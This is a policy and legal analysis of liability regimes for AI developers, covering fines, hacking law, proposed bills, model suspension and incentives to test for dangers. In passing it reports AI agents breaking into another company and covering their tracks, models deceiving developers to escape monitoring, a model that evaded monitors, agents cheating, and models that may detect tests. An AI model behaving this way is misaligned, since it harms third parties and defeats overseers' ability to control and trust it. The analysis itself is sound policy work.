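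The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

| Law | In force | What can lead to a fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Failing to publish or report, making false statements, breaking one's own framework | $1m per violation |
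| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Broadly the same failures | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Breach of the Act, if intentional or negligent | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The California and New York fines don't depend on how often a model misbehaves. If a model killed 60 people despite every safeguard, a California developer would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and reported the deaths on time, but up to $1m if it had not reported them. Developers can report harms they can't prevent, so a penalty can bring the number of unreported harms close to zero even where it can't reduce the harms themselves.

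Regulators and insurers could learn a lot from such reports, since they have few other ways to count near misses. But SB 53 covers few near misses. Most of its categories of critical safety incident involve death or injury, or a disaster that seriously harms more than 50 people or does over $1bn of damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. One category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company and copied its files, without deceiving its developer, would probably fall outside the definition.

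A developer's duty to follow its own framework comes closest to regulating the model itself. But the developer writes the framework, so the threat of a fine encourages it to promise procedures rather than results, and to promise few procedures. In the EU, the European Commission can fine a provider for doing too little about a systemic risk. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that had taken every reasonable step would have a good defence.

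### How large a fine has to be

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10bn in the third quarter. At that rate, it takes in $1m about every 13 minutes. The maximum European fine would be $1.2bn on annual revenue of $40bn.

A $1m fine is small relative to a large developer's revenue, but its deterrent effect depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. The fine is probably enough to make companies publish a framework, because publishing costs little and everyone can see whether a company has done it. But if reporting an incident would cost a developer a $100m contract, concealing it is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. With a one in four chance of discovery, the expected fine is only $250,000.

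Whistleblowers can raise the chance that a violation is discovered. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and lets courts award legal fees to employees who win their cases. Raising the chance of discovery from one in four to three in four increases the expected fine as much as tripling the fine would.

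Legislators have considered much larger amounts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have set fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $1bn of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100m and $300m. The governor vetoed the bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislators originally set maximum fines of $10m and $30m, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment reduced them to $1m and $3m.

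### Why hacking law fits agents badly

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists its principal offences, which include intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, doing so to defraud, and knowingly sending code and thereby intentionally causing damage. Someone who suffers a loss from a violation can also sue. This could help a company that has spent heavily on investigating an intrusion and has no claim in tort, but the company would have to show that the defendant broke the Act.

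After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why the substitution fails in law. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no one at the company had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the present Act.

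A company normally has a guilty state of mind only if someone who works for it has one. An AI agent can choose a target, find a password and cover its tracks, which would show intention in a human, but the law does not count it as a person or an employee. The Act requires the same defendant to have both legal personality and intention, so a company would not normally meet the requirement if only the agent had anything like intention.

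Cohen and colleagues see a way round this in a clause that covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that a developer is reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to the internet. That is plausibly reckless, but under the clause recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove.

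The precedents they cite don't quite cover behaviour that an AI system learns in training. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers without further direction. In a 2021 case, a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that did unintended damage. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche had chosen to send the update. Wu (2026) describes a similar, newer case, in which a federal court stopped Perplexity from using its shopping agent to help customers on Amazon. Perplexity had built the agent to visit such sites, so the model's intent was not at issue.

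The argument for prosecution gets stronger as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents could do this. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes a similar case involving dogs. Marjorie Knoller kept walking two large dogs unmuzzled through an apartment building, despite repeated warnings and about 30 threatening incidents, until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. California's Supreme Court later held that the murder charge required awareness of endangering someone's life, but not intent to kill.

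A developer that ignored one break-in after another by its AI system would be in a similar position, provided it had a way to prevent them. But the developer would know only of a risk, and ignoring a known risk usually amounts to recklessness, whereas the knowledge relevant under hacking law is of a particular entry into a particular computer. Juries and prosecutors have been reluctant to blame manufacturers even for recklessness. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had knowingly put savings ahead of safety, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

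Britain may have the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage to computers. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told prosecutors to give priority to cases of hacking with AI, but an executive order can't remove a statute's intent requirement.

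Even an uncertain threat of prosecution may affect what companies do. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to assess and record the risk before weakening a safeguard, and to name the staff who approved the change. This could make someone think about the danger before signing, but a company could also just produce a file for its lawyers and run the same test.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicts that companies would take more care in how they train agents if they expected to be held responsible for what the agents did.

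According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent was capable of hacking and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so prosecutors could easily prove that they knew or had reason to know. Most cases would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which courts would probably have to decide.

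This removes the need to prove that anyone meant to break in, but the developer keeps much the same defence as in negligence. If no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the agent, the developer hasn't committed the offence. The bill would therefore put more pressure on developers to suppress the hacking they know how to suppress, but would do little about other hacking. It mainly adds the threat of prison and a legal claim for victims who have none under tort law. Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face jail.

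For the largest harms, prison has an advantage over damages because an executive can be imprisoned even if the company has too little money to pay damages. Yet the "had reason to know" standard does not require actual knowledge, so an executive could be guilty without having realised there was any danger. Criminal law sometimes punishes carelessness, but Just Security notes that it generally reserves punishment for people who acted deliberately.

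The rule for operators, the businesses and people who run agents, is less clear. In MeriTalk's summary, it covers an operator that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. If "knowingly" means only knowing that one is running an agent, almost every user meets that requirement, and a court would have to decide what recklessness means in a machine. Hawley's own description is narrower, because it requires the user to be reckless in deploying the agent. If the agent hacked a rival's customer list, the used-car dealer who asked only for more sales might be liable under this broad reading of MeriTalk's summary, but probably not under Hawley's description.

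Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to block developers and operators from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. They could do this before a large loss occurred, which matters when a company could never cover such a loss.

The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) appeared. It would lapse at the end of the current Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at the hearing that preceded the bill, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Ohm, a witness, wanted Congress to adopt strict liability and thought that the need to prove intent would limit what criminal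 law could do.

Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. It has progressed further, passing the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The text printed by the U.S. Congress defines a chatbot partly by the fact that its developer has not fully predetermined its responses, so legislators clearly had learned behaviour in mind. The target is also well chosen, because a developer can describe this conduct in advance, test for it and filter it, and hardly anyone would lose anything of value if chatbots stopped doing it.

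### Convicting a company that was not at fault

A proposal posted online after the Hugging Face breach, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would go beyond both bills. Whoever deployed a model would be as criminally liable for its acts as for their own, and if a crime required intention, the court would consider whether the AI had it. The proposal is based on corporate criminal liability, under which American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, even if nobody told the employee to do it.

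Supporters of a no-fault rule argue that the company best able to prevent harm should be liable for all of it. They reason that a fault rule rewards companies for procedures that make them look blameless, while a no-fault rule rewards them only for reducing crime. A no-fault rule would also close the gap in hacking law without requiring Congress to rewrite each offence.

One critic replied that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills and may have been negligent, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as having deliberately bitten the victim. Another objection was that the comparison with employees is weaker than it seems. Federal law may allow the prosecution of a company for one junior employee's misconduct, but Justice Department guidelines usually discourage it, so OpenAI would probably not have faced charges if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. The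 employee would have been charged and would have lost access to the company's computers.

The critics also asked for a case in which damages would fail to deter but a no-fault conviction would succeed. The earlier analysis of tort law suggests some, such as an agent that enters a database without damaging anything, or one that takes small sums from thousands of people who never sue. If victims recover nothing, a no-fault fine equal to the harm gives the developer the same incentive as strict liability. If they already recover their full losses, the fine makes the developer pay twice and so spend too much on safety, though a legislature could avoid this by deducting damages from the fine.

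A fine of that kind doesn't need to be criminal, though. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which makes payment less likely than in a civil case. A conviction adds public condemnation, but this loses much of its force if careful and careless companies receive the same verdict. A customer who hears of a developer's conviction would learn that its model did harm, but not whether the developer could have prevented it. It is reasonable to require no-fault payment where tort law leaves a gap, but the case for treating the harm as a crime is weak.

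### Suspending, deleting or punishing the model

Regulators can also act on the model itself. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Florida's Attorney General has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside party, Dickinson Wright reports. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, with penalties of up to $20m per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A company fully controls whether it keeps a working off switch and obeys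 an order to use it, so these penalties can deter disobedience no matter how unpredictable the model is.

Suspending a model stops it from doing harm even where deterrence fails, and costs the developer more than most fines. With sales of $10bn a quarter, OpenAI would lose over $3bn from a month's suspension. Commenters on the no-fault proposal suggested that, as punishment for a serious crime, nobody could run the model or closely related models for a set period, and the developer would have to show that it had made them safer before they returned.

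Much of the burden of a suspension falls on other people. A hospital could lose its software because a stranger's unusual prompt led the same model to commit a crime. If a court suspended the system in the worked example for one month after each harm, the four harms a year that no safeguard can prevent would close it for a third of the year. At the best level of safety spending, it would hardly ever be open. Such a rule makes sense for rare and serious misconduct but would amount to a ban if applied to common errors.

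An order to retrain a model is less severe than an order to delete it, but harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to rely on tests that the model may detect. Deletion is easier for a court to check, at least where no copies have left the company. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with the photo-storage company Everalbum required it to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos, after the agency alleged that it had misled those users. In 2023 the agency required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built from customers' images, and banned it for five years from using face recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

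The threat of deletion is strongest just after release, when the developer has paid for training but recovered little of the cost. It is weak if the developer was about to replace the model anyway. Deletion also removes only one set of weights, and a new model trained on the same data and rewards may well acquire the same disposition. An order against the developer doesn't cover copies of the weights that have already been published.

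In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) ask whether the law should convict an AI when it does something that would be a crime for a human and no person behind it is to blame. They find a coherent argument for punishment, since it could express society's condemnation and discourage people from building or using such systems, because they would lose a valuable asset. Both effects work on humans. A deployed model whose weights no longer change can't learn from being punished, and other models would be influenced only if developers put the example into their training or instructions. Even then, the influence might be modest, since many agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing cheats rejected.

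Abbott and Sarch conclude that smaller changes to the law would bring most of the benefits of treating machines as persons without the trouble. One such change is to make a named person responsible for each system. That person could be punished for poor supervision, and so would have a strong reason to insist on tests and safeguards. If neither would help, the person could protect themselves only by refusing to let the system run.

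## Whether liability discourages developers from looking for dangers

The threat of damages or punishment gives a developer a reason to test its models, but it can also discourage testing. A developer usually can't suppress a learned behaviour until somebody finds it, and finding it creates test results, emails and reports that wouldn't exist if the developer had never looked. If the developer releases the model and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use those records to show that the developer knew of the danger. Under a fault rule, that knowledge may decide the case and may also justify punitive damages.

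The law limits what a company can gain by staying ignorant. Mukherjee and Chang note that American product law treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. But a victim who relies on this rule has to show which test a reasonable developer would have run and what it would have found, which is hard if nobody had described the behaviour before the accident.

### A cheap test that does not pay

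Suppose a developer is about to sell an agent that runs warehouse machinery. There is a one in ten chance that the agent has learned to switch off safety sensors when they slow it down, in which case workers will suffer $40m of injuries. A $100,000 test would show whether it has. The developer could then retrain the agent for $5m, which would cut the injuries to $20m, but no known method would prevent the rest. The agent is so profitable that the developer would release it even after a bad result.

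The test is well worth running because, one time in ten, it leads to retraining that costs $5m and prevents $20m of injuries, for an average benefit of $1.5m. A court that judged care perfectly would give the developer an incentive to run it. After retraining, the developer would owe nothing for the remaining injuries, because no worthwhile precaution would have prevented them. A developer that skipped the test would be negligent and would owe at least $20m for the injuries that retraining would have prevented.

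Real courts depend on the evidence that victims can find. Suppose that victims of an untested agent win a quarter of the time, because they struggle to prove that the developer should have run the test. Victims who can produce a report predicting their injuries win three quarters of the time, even though the developer retrained the agent. If the agent has the habit, a developer that didn't test expects to pay $10m in damages. A developer that tested and retrained expects to pay $20m, made up of $15m in damages and $5m for retraining. Finding the habit therefore costs the developer an extra $10m. On average, the developer loses $1.1m by running a test that would leave society $1.4m better off.

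Testing would save a developer more money than it costs if victims won more than about 53 per cent of their cases against developers that never tested.

### What juries and lawyers do with bad news

Juries seem to punish companies for having studied a danger. In an experiment described in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), 489 Americans eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had rejected a safer electrical system, which would have cost $40m and prevented ten deaths. The median punitive award was $1m when the company had done no analysis and merely believed the risk was small. It rose to $3.5m when the company had weighed the cost against the deaths, valuing each life at $800,000, and to $10m when it had used the government's figure of $3m a life. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the company's figure as a minimum their award had to beat. *Corporate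 Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) had reported that analysis also made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 article says their frequency didn't change.

In a follow-up experiment, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to make other parts of its cars safer. The median award fell back to $1m, and 76 per cent of participants favoured punitive damages, compared with 85 per cent when the company had done no analysis. With a good explanation, then, a company that had done the analysis was treated slightly better than one that had not. However, all these companies had turned down a known improvement, so jurors might be more lenient towards a developer that found a danger and did everything it could to address it.

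Viscusi argues that verdicts like the one against General Motors in 1999 discouraged American carmakers from studying safety risks. The jury in that case, which concerned fuel fires, ordered the company to pay $4.8bn in punitive damages. An internal memo had valued the benefit of preventing such fires at about $2.40 per car, whereas moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Using the value of life that economists had adopted by then, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77, so a better analysis would have favoured moving the tank. By 2014, when General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, it had told staff to avoid the word "defect", and its 315-page internal investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Viscusi infers that the verdicts contributed to this behaviour but doesn't measure their effect, and the behaviour may have had other causes.

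Computer security offers more direct evidence. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, draw on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After a break-in, companies often put lawyers in charge of the investigation, because legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court. The lawyers frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. They also often refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that some lawyers try to prevent damning risk assessments even before a break-in. The interviews show that companies give up useful knowledge to avoid creating evidence, but not how many later attacks resulted.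 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is no reason to think AI will be immune to the same problem.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour, while the developers who could foresee it have little incentive to try.

People predict one another's behaviour by imagining what others know and want. They do the same with AI systems, particularly ones that speak fluently, but these systems can learn patterns that no human would. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow behind them. Rane attributes a fatal Uber crash to a self-driving system that did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Claude stocked tungsten cubes when Anthropic put it in charge of an office shop. Asking a model to explain itself helps little, because the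 explanation can be persuasive but false. Training on human ratings can make this worse, because raters reject obvious falsehoods but reward some believable ones.

Developers can't predict all this behaviour either, but they know to expect surprises and have the access and computing power to look for them. Rane is wrong that the leading developers don't publish any tests of how their models can go wrong. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, which refers to a safety scorecard that the company publishes, and OpenAI has also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors. So the fear of creating evidence doesn't stop all testing. But outsiders can't tell which tests a developer chose not to run, or which results it left out.

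Rane's solution is a set of presumptions that put the burden on the developer. Regulators would assume that people will wrongly credit AI systems with human-like understanding, and that developers need incentives to test and to share the results. Courts would assume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these assumptions with four kinds of evidence:

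- a published analysis of the model's behaviour, including how it is likely to fail;
- tests by independent parties on a representative sample of real uses;
- data and code that let outsiders check the results, in confidence if necessary;
- a new review before anyone uses the model for a different purpose.

Rane supports the last requirement with the case of an American risk-scoring tool that its makers built for bail decisions and later sold for sentencing.

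In the warehouse example, a presumption against untested systems would have to raise the victims' chance of winning above 53 per cent to make the test worth its cost. The presumption would work less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything its users will ask, and the model may behave better in tests than in use. Rane does not make clear what happens to a developer that publishes a bad result, but suggests that disclosure would reduce the developer's responsibility by making the harm more foreseeable to others. That may be fair to a warehouse owner who reads the analysis and buys the agent anyway, but not to a worker who has never seen the analysis.

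### If the developer pays whether or not it knew

A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that no-fault liability avoids the problem, because a company that pays regardless of what it knew gains nothing by staying ignorant. The warehouse example supports this as long as victims can easily prove what injured them. Under strict liability, a developer whose agent has the habit pays $40m if it never tested and $25m if it tested and retrained.

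Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial solution, because a jury that reads a damning internal report may still add punitive damages or award more for pain and suffering. In the example, the developer would lose money by running the test if the report led to more than $14m in additional awards. A legislature could abolish such awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would sacrifice too much deterrence, since compensation alone often deters too little.

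Victims must also prove causation under either rule. Suppose that, without the report, half of the injured workers cannot show that the agent, rather than a colleague, switched off the sensor. A developer that did not test the agent then pays only $20m under strict liability. With the report, every worker can prove the cause, so a developer that tested pays for all $20m of the remaining injuries as well as the $5m retraining. The table shows the developer's costs if the agent has the habit, excluding the price of the test.

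| Rule | Never tests ($m) | Tests and retrains ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, perfect courts | At least 20 | 5 |
| Negligence, victims win more often with the report | 10 | 20 |
| Strict liability, cause easy to prove | 40 | 25 |
| Strict liability, cause hard to prove without the report | 20 | 25 |

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation even more dangerous to a developer, since victims need to prove little else. Strict liability could also affect how a developer releases a model. If criminals use a hosted model in a cyberattack, the developer's logs may show it. If they use a copy of published weights, the victims may never learn which model was involved. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the developer a reason to prefer the less traceable release. But negligence also gives the developer a reason to hesitate, because a court may hold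 that publishing the weights was careless.

Strict liability may also discourage victims from investigating. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness look into what the company did, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls. Under strict liability, plaintiffs need to prove only harm and its cause, so they have less reason to look. Punitive damages partly correct this by rewarding plaintiffs who find evidence of misconduct, but they also give companies a reason to avoid creating such evidence.

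Ramakrishnan concludes that liability may do more harm than it prevents. That seems too pessimistic for harms that are easy to trace, such as an agent deleting a customer's files and leaving a log. It is more convincing for bad medical advice or help with a cyberattack, where the developer's own tests may be the best evidence that the model played a part. Whatever the liability rule, bad test results can also drive away customers and attract regulators.

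### Protecting the results, or penalising ignorance

One remedy is to keep honest safety research away from the jury. Viscusi would let a company use its own risk analysis to show that a safety measure was not worth its cost, but would not let plaintiffs introduce the analysis first. The company would lose this protection if the analysis showed that the measure was worth its cost and the company left it out. If the warehouse developer could keep its report out of court, the victims of the retrained agent would win only a quarter of the time. The developer would expect to pay $5m in damages and $5m for retraining, the same $10m as if it had never tested. Protection therefore removes the penalty for testing but gives the developer no incentive to test. It also withholds useful evidence from injured people.

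Schwarcz and colleagues try to limit that problem by combining confidentiality with disclosure. Companies could investigate a break-in confidentially without involving lawyers at every step, but would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reports that some courts doubt whether existing privilege covers investigators' reports, so the new protection would be more dependable. However, Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains that it would not cover security measures taken before a break-in. A similar protection for AI would encourage developers to investigate accidents, but it would not help the warehouse developer, whose problem concerns a test before release.

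*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that companies voluntarily submit anonymised incident reports to a government database and receive analysis and safety advice in return. Other developers could learn from an incident without the report helping anyone sue. Anonymity might be hard to preserve, though, when only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that showed the need for such an arrangement. Senator Hawley wanted developers to face product liability, while Chris Painter, the president of METR, wanted them to tell the public more about incidents. A developer is less likely to volunteer that information if plaintiffs can use every disclosure against it.

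The opposite approach is to penalise developers for not looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such evaluators. These penalties have limited effect because they apply only once a victim has won. In the warehouse example, where victims of the untested agent win a quarter of the time, the extra damages would have to exceed $44m, on top of $40m in compensation, before testing became cheaper than not testing. A presumption against untested systems does more because it helps victims win. It would also work well alongside protected reports. If it raised the victims' chance of winning to one half, a developer that had not tested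 its system would expect to pay $20m, twice the cost of testing and retraining with a protected report.

Whistleblowers can expose a result a company has hidden or a test it decided to skip. The Raine complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. California's protection for safety staff makes reporting such decisions less risky. But staff can't report a behaviour that nobody has looked for, and a company that fears leaks may write less down.

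Ramakrishnan doubts that any adjustment to liability will be enough, and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". The companies that build the newest models hold most of the expertise and information about them, so society depends on those companies to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well. Ramakrishnan would therefore require developers to investigate the risks, and would give officials or independent experts the power to check their work before the risks cause harm. Safety agencies in other industries already have some of these powers, such as requiring tests of chemicals. The EU's required evaluations and Illinois's planned audits are partial steps towards this proposal.

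Required tests keep developers from avoiding knowledge of a danger, but only if the rule-makers have thought of that danger. Outside evaluators are better placed than the developer to look for other dangers because they don't pay damages for what they find. At present they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its models, which gives them their own reason not to press too hard. A legal right of access would remove that reason.

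## What firms have done when harm became costly

Theory predicts that people take more care when they expect to pay for accidents. Studies of hospitals, roads and medical devices only partly support this, and one found that fear of liability drove suppliers out of a market. The evidence on AI is much thinner, consisting of a few lawsuits, most of them settled or undecided, and the changes companies made during those suits.

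### Hospitals

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could recover for pain and suffering caused by medical malpractice. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black examined whether hospitals in these states then became less safe. To account for nationwide trends, they compared changes in the five states with changes over the same years in 26 states that adopted no cap. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports that they used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 indicators of avoidable harm. Harmful events rose by 16 per cent after the caps, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 per cent.

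That is a large effect for a weak threat. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing an early draft for Jotwell, notes that only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and that a claim rarely raises the individual doctor's insurance premium. She also reports that the increase was gradual and that deaths did not rise. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that, because only five states changed their law, something else that happened in those states could explain the result.

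Most other research found no such effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of the 12 studies that used measures such as safety indicators or patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses. Needleman, who argues for raising or abolishing California's cap, replies that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect, and that in all but one of those on legal reform the estimates were consistent with worse care. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, finds instead that caps reduce the amount of treatment without generally harming patients. This suggests that doctors had been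 giving some of that treatment only to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Caps probably have little effect on deaths. They may well increase lesser injuries, but the evidence for that rests heavily on one study.

Changing the standard of care may work differently from changing the amount of damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no sign that it got worse when states relaxed them. Perhaps hospitals keep a good practice once they have adopted it. If AI developers do the same, they could keep using a test or filter that a court had made part of reasonable care, even if later courts were more lenient.

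### Roads

Sixteen American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, beginning in 1971. Injured people claim on their own insurance and can sue the driver who hit them only if their injuries are serious enough, so careless drivers pay less. These laws limit liability, whereas no-fault liability for AI developers would extend it.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault, which limits lawsuits over accidents, made insurance compulsory at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, which earlier studies had not done, they compared no-fault states with states that had only made insurance compulsory. They estimate that the limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, or between 2,400 and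 3,200 a year nationwide. The estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law.

Earlier studies of the same question variously found that deaths increased, decreased or did not change. According to Engstrom, the evidence remains mixed after nearly a dozen attempts to answer it.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance makes drivers less careful. Each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2 per cent. Compulsory insurance for AI developers would risk the same moral hazard.

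Drivers are in some ways a demanding test of deterrence, because the risk of dying in a crash already gives them a strong reason to avoid one. An AI company's executives face no such danger from their chatbot, so liability might influence them more. But a developer may not know how to make its model behave better, whereas a driver can slow down.

### Suppliers that leave the market

The clearest evidence that liability changes company behaviour comes from medical implants, though it does not show that liability made products safer. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies sold polymers to the makers of implants such as heart valves and artificial joints. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its products failed. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar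 lawsuits over breast implants.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined American patents for medical devices with application dates between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to see the effect on products that had not failed. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices. The fall began at once and grew as more suppliers withdrew. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could buy polymers elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting didn't change, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no role in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

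This fits the theory of activity levels. DuPont could do little to make Vitek's implants safer and had little to lose by leaving the implant market, so it stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI, where large companies supply general-purpose technology to many small firms that would go bankrupt if they faced serious claims. A model provider might, for example, refuse to serve companies that make mental-health apps, however careful those companies were.

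Liability does not usually reduce innovation, and Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies that found the opposite effect. In one, companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. In the other, their own, medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, probably because doctors then had less use for safer equipment.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) is a later study of companies that made the harmful products themselves, which puts them closer to the position of an AI developer. It followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was under way, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for a new product of the kind in dispute. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, and patenting did not fall. Devices that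 came out during or after a lawsuit were safer than earlier ones. Lawsuits therefore seem to have delayed new products and improved them, though it is hard to tell from the study whether the companies would have fixed known faults anyway.

Firms may have delayed partly because a redesign can be evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a case. AI companies have mostly changed their products without waiting, perhaps because they can update a hosted service overnight and would face new claims every week if they didn't.

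### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with Google and its parent company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots that played a *Game of Thrones* character. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that the company neither offered help nor told his parent when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

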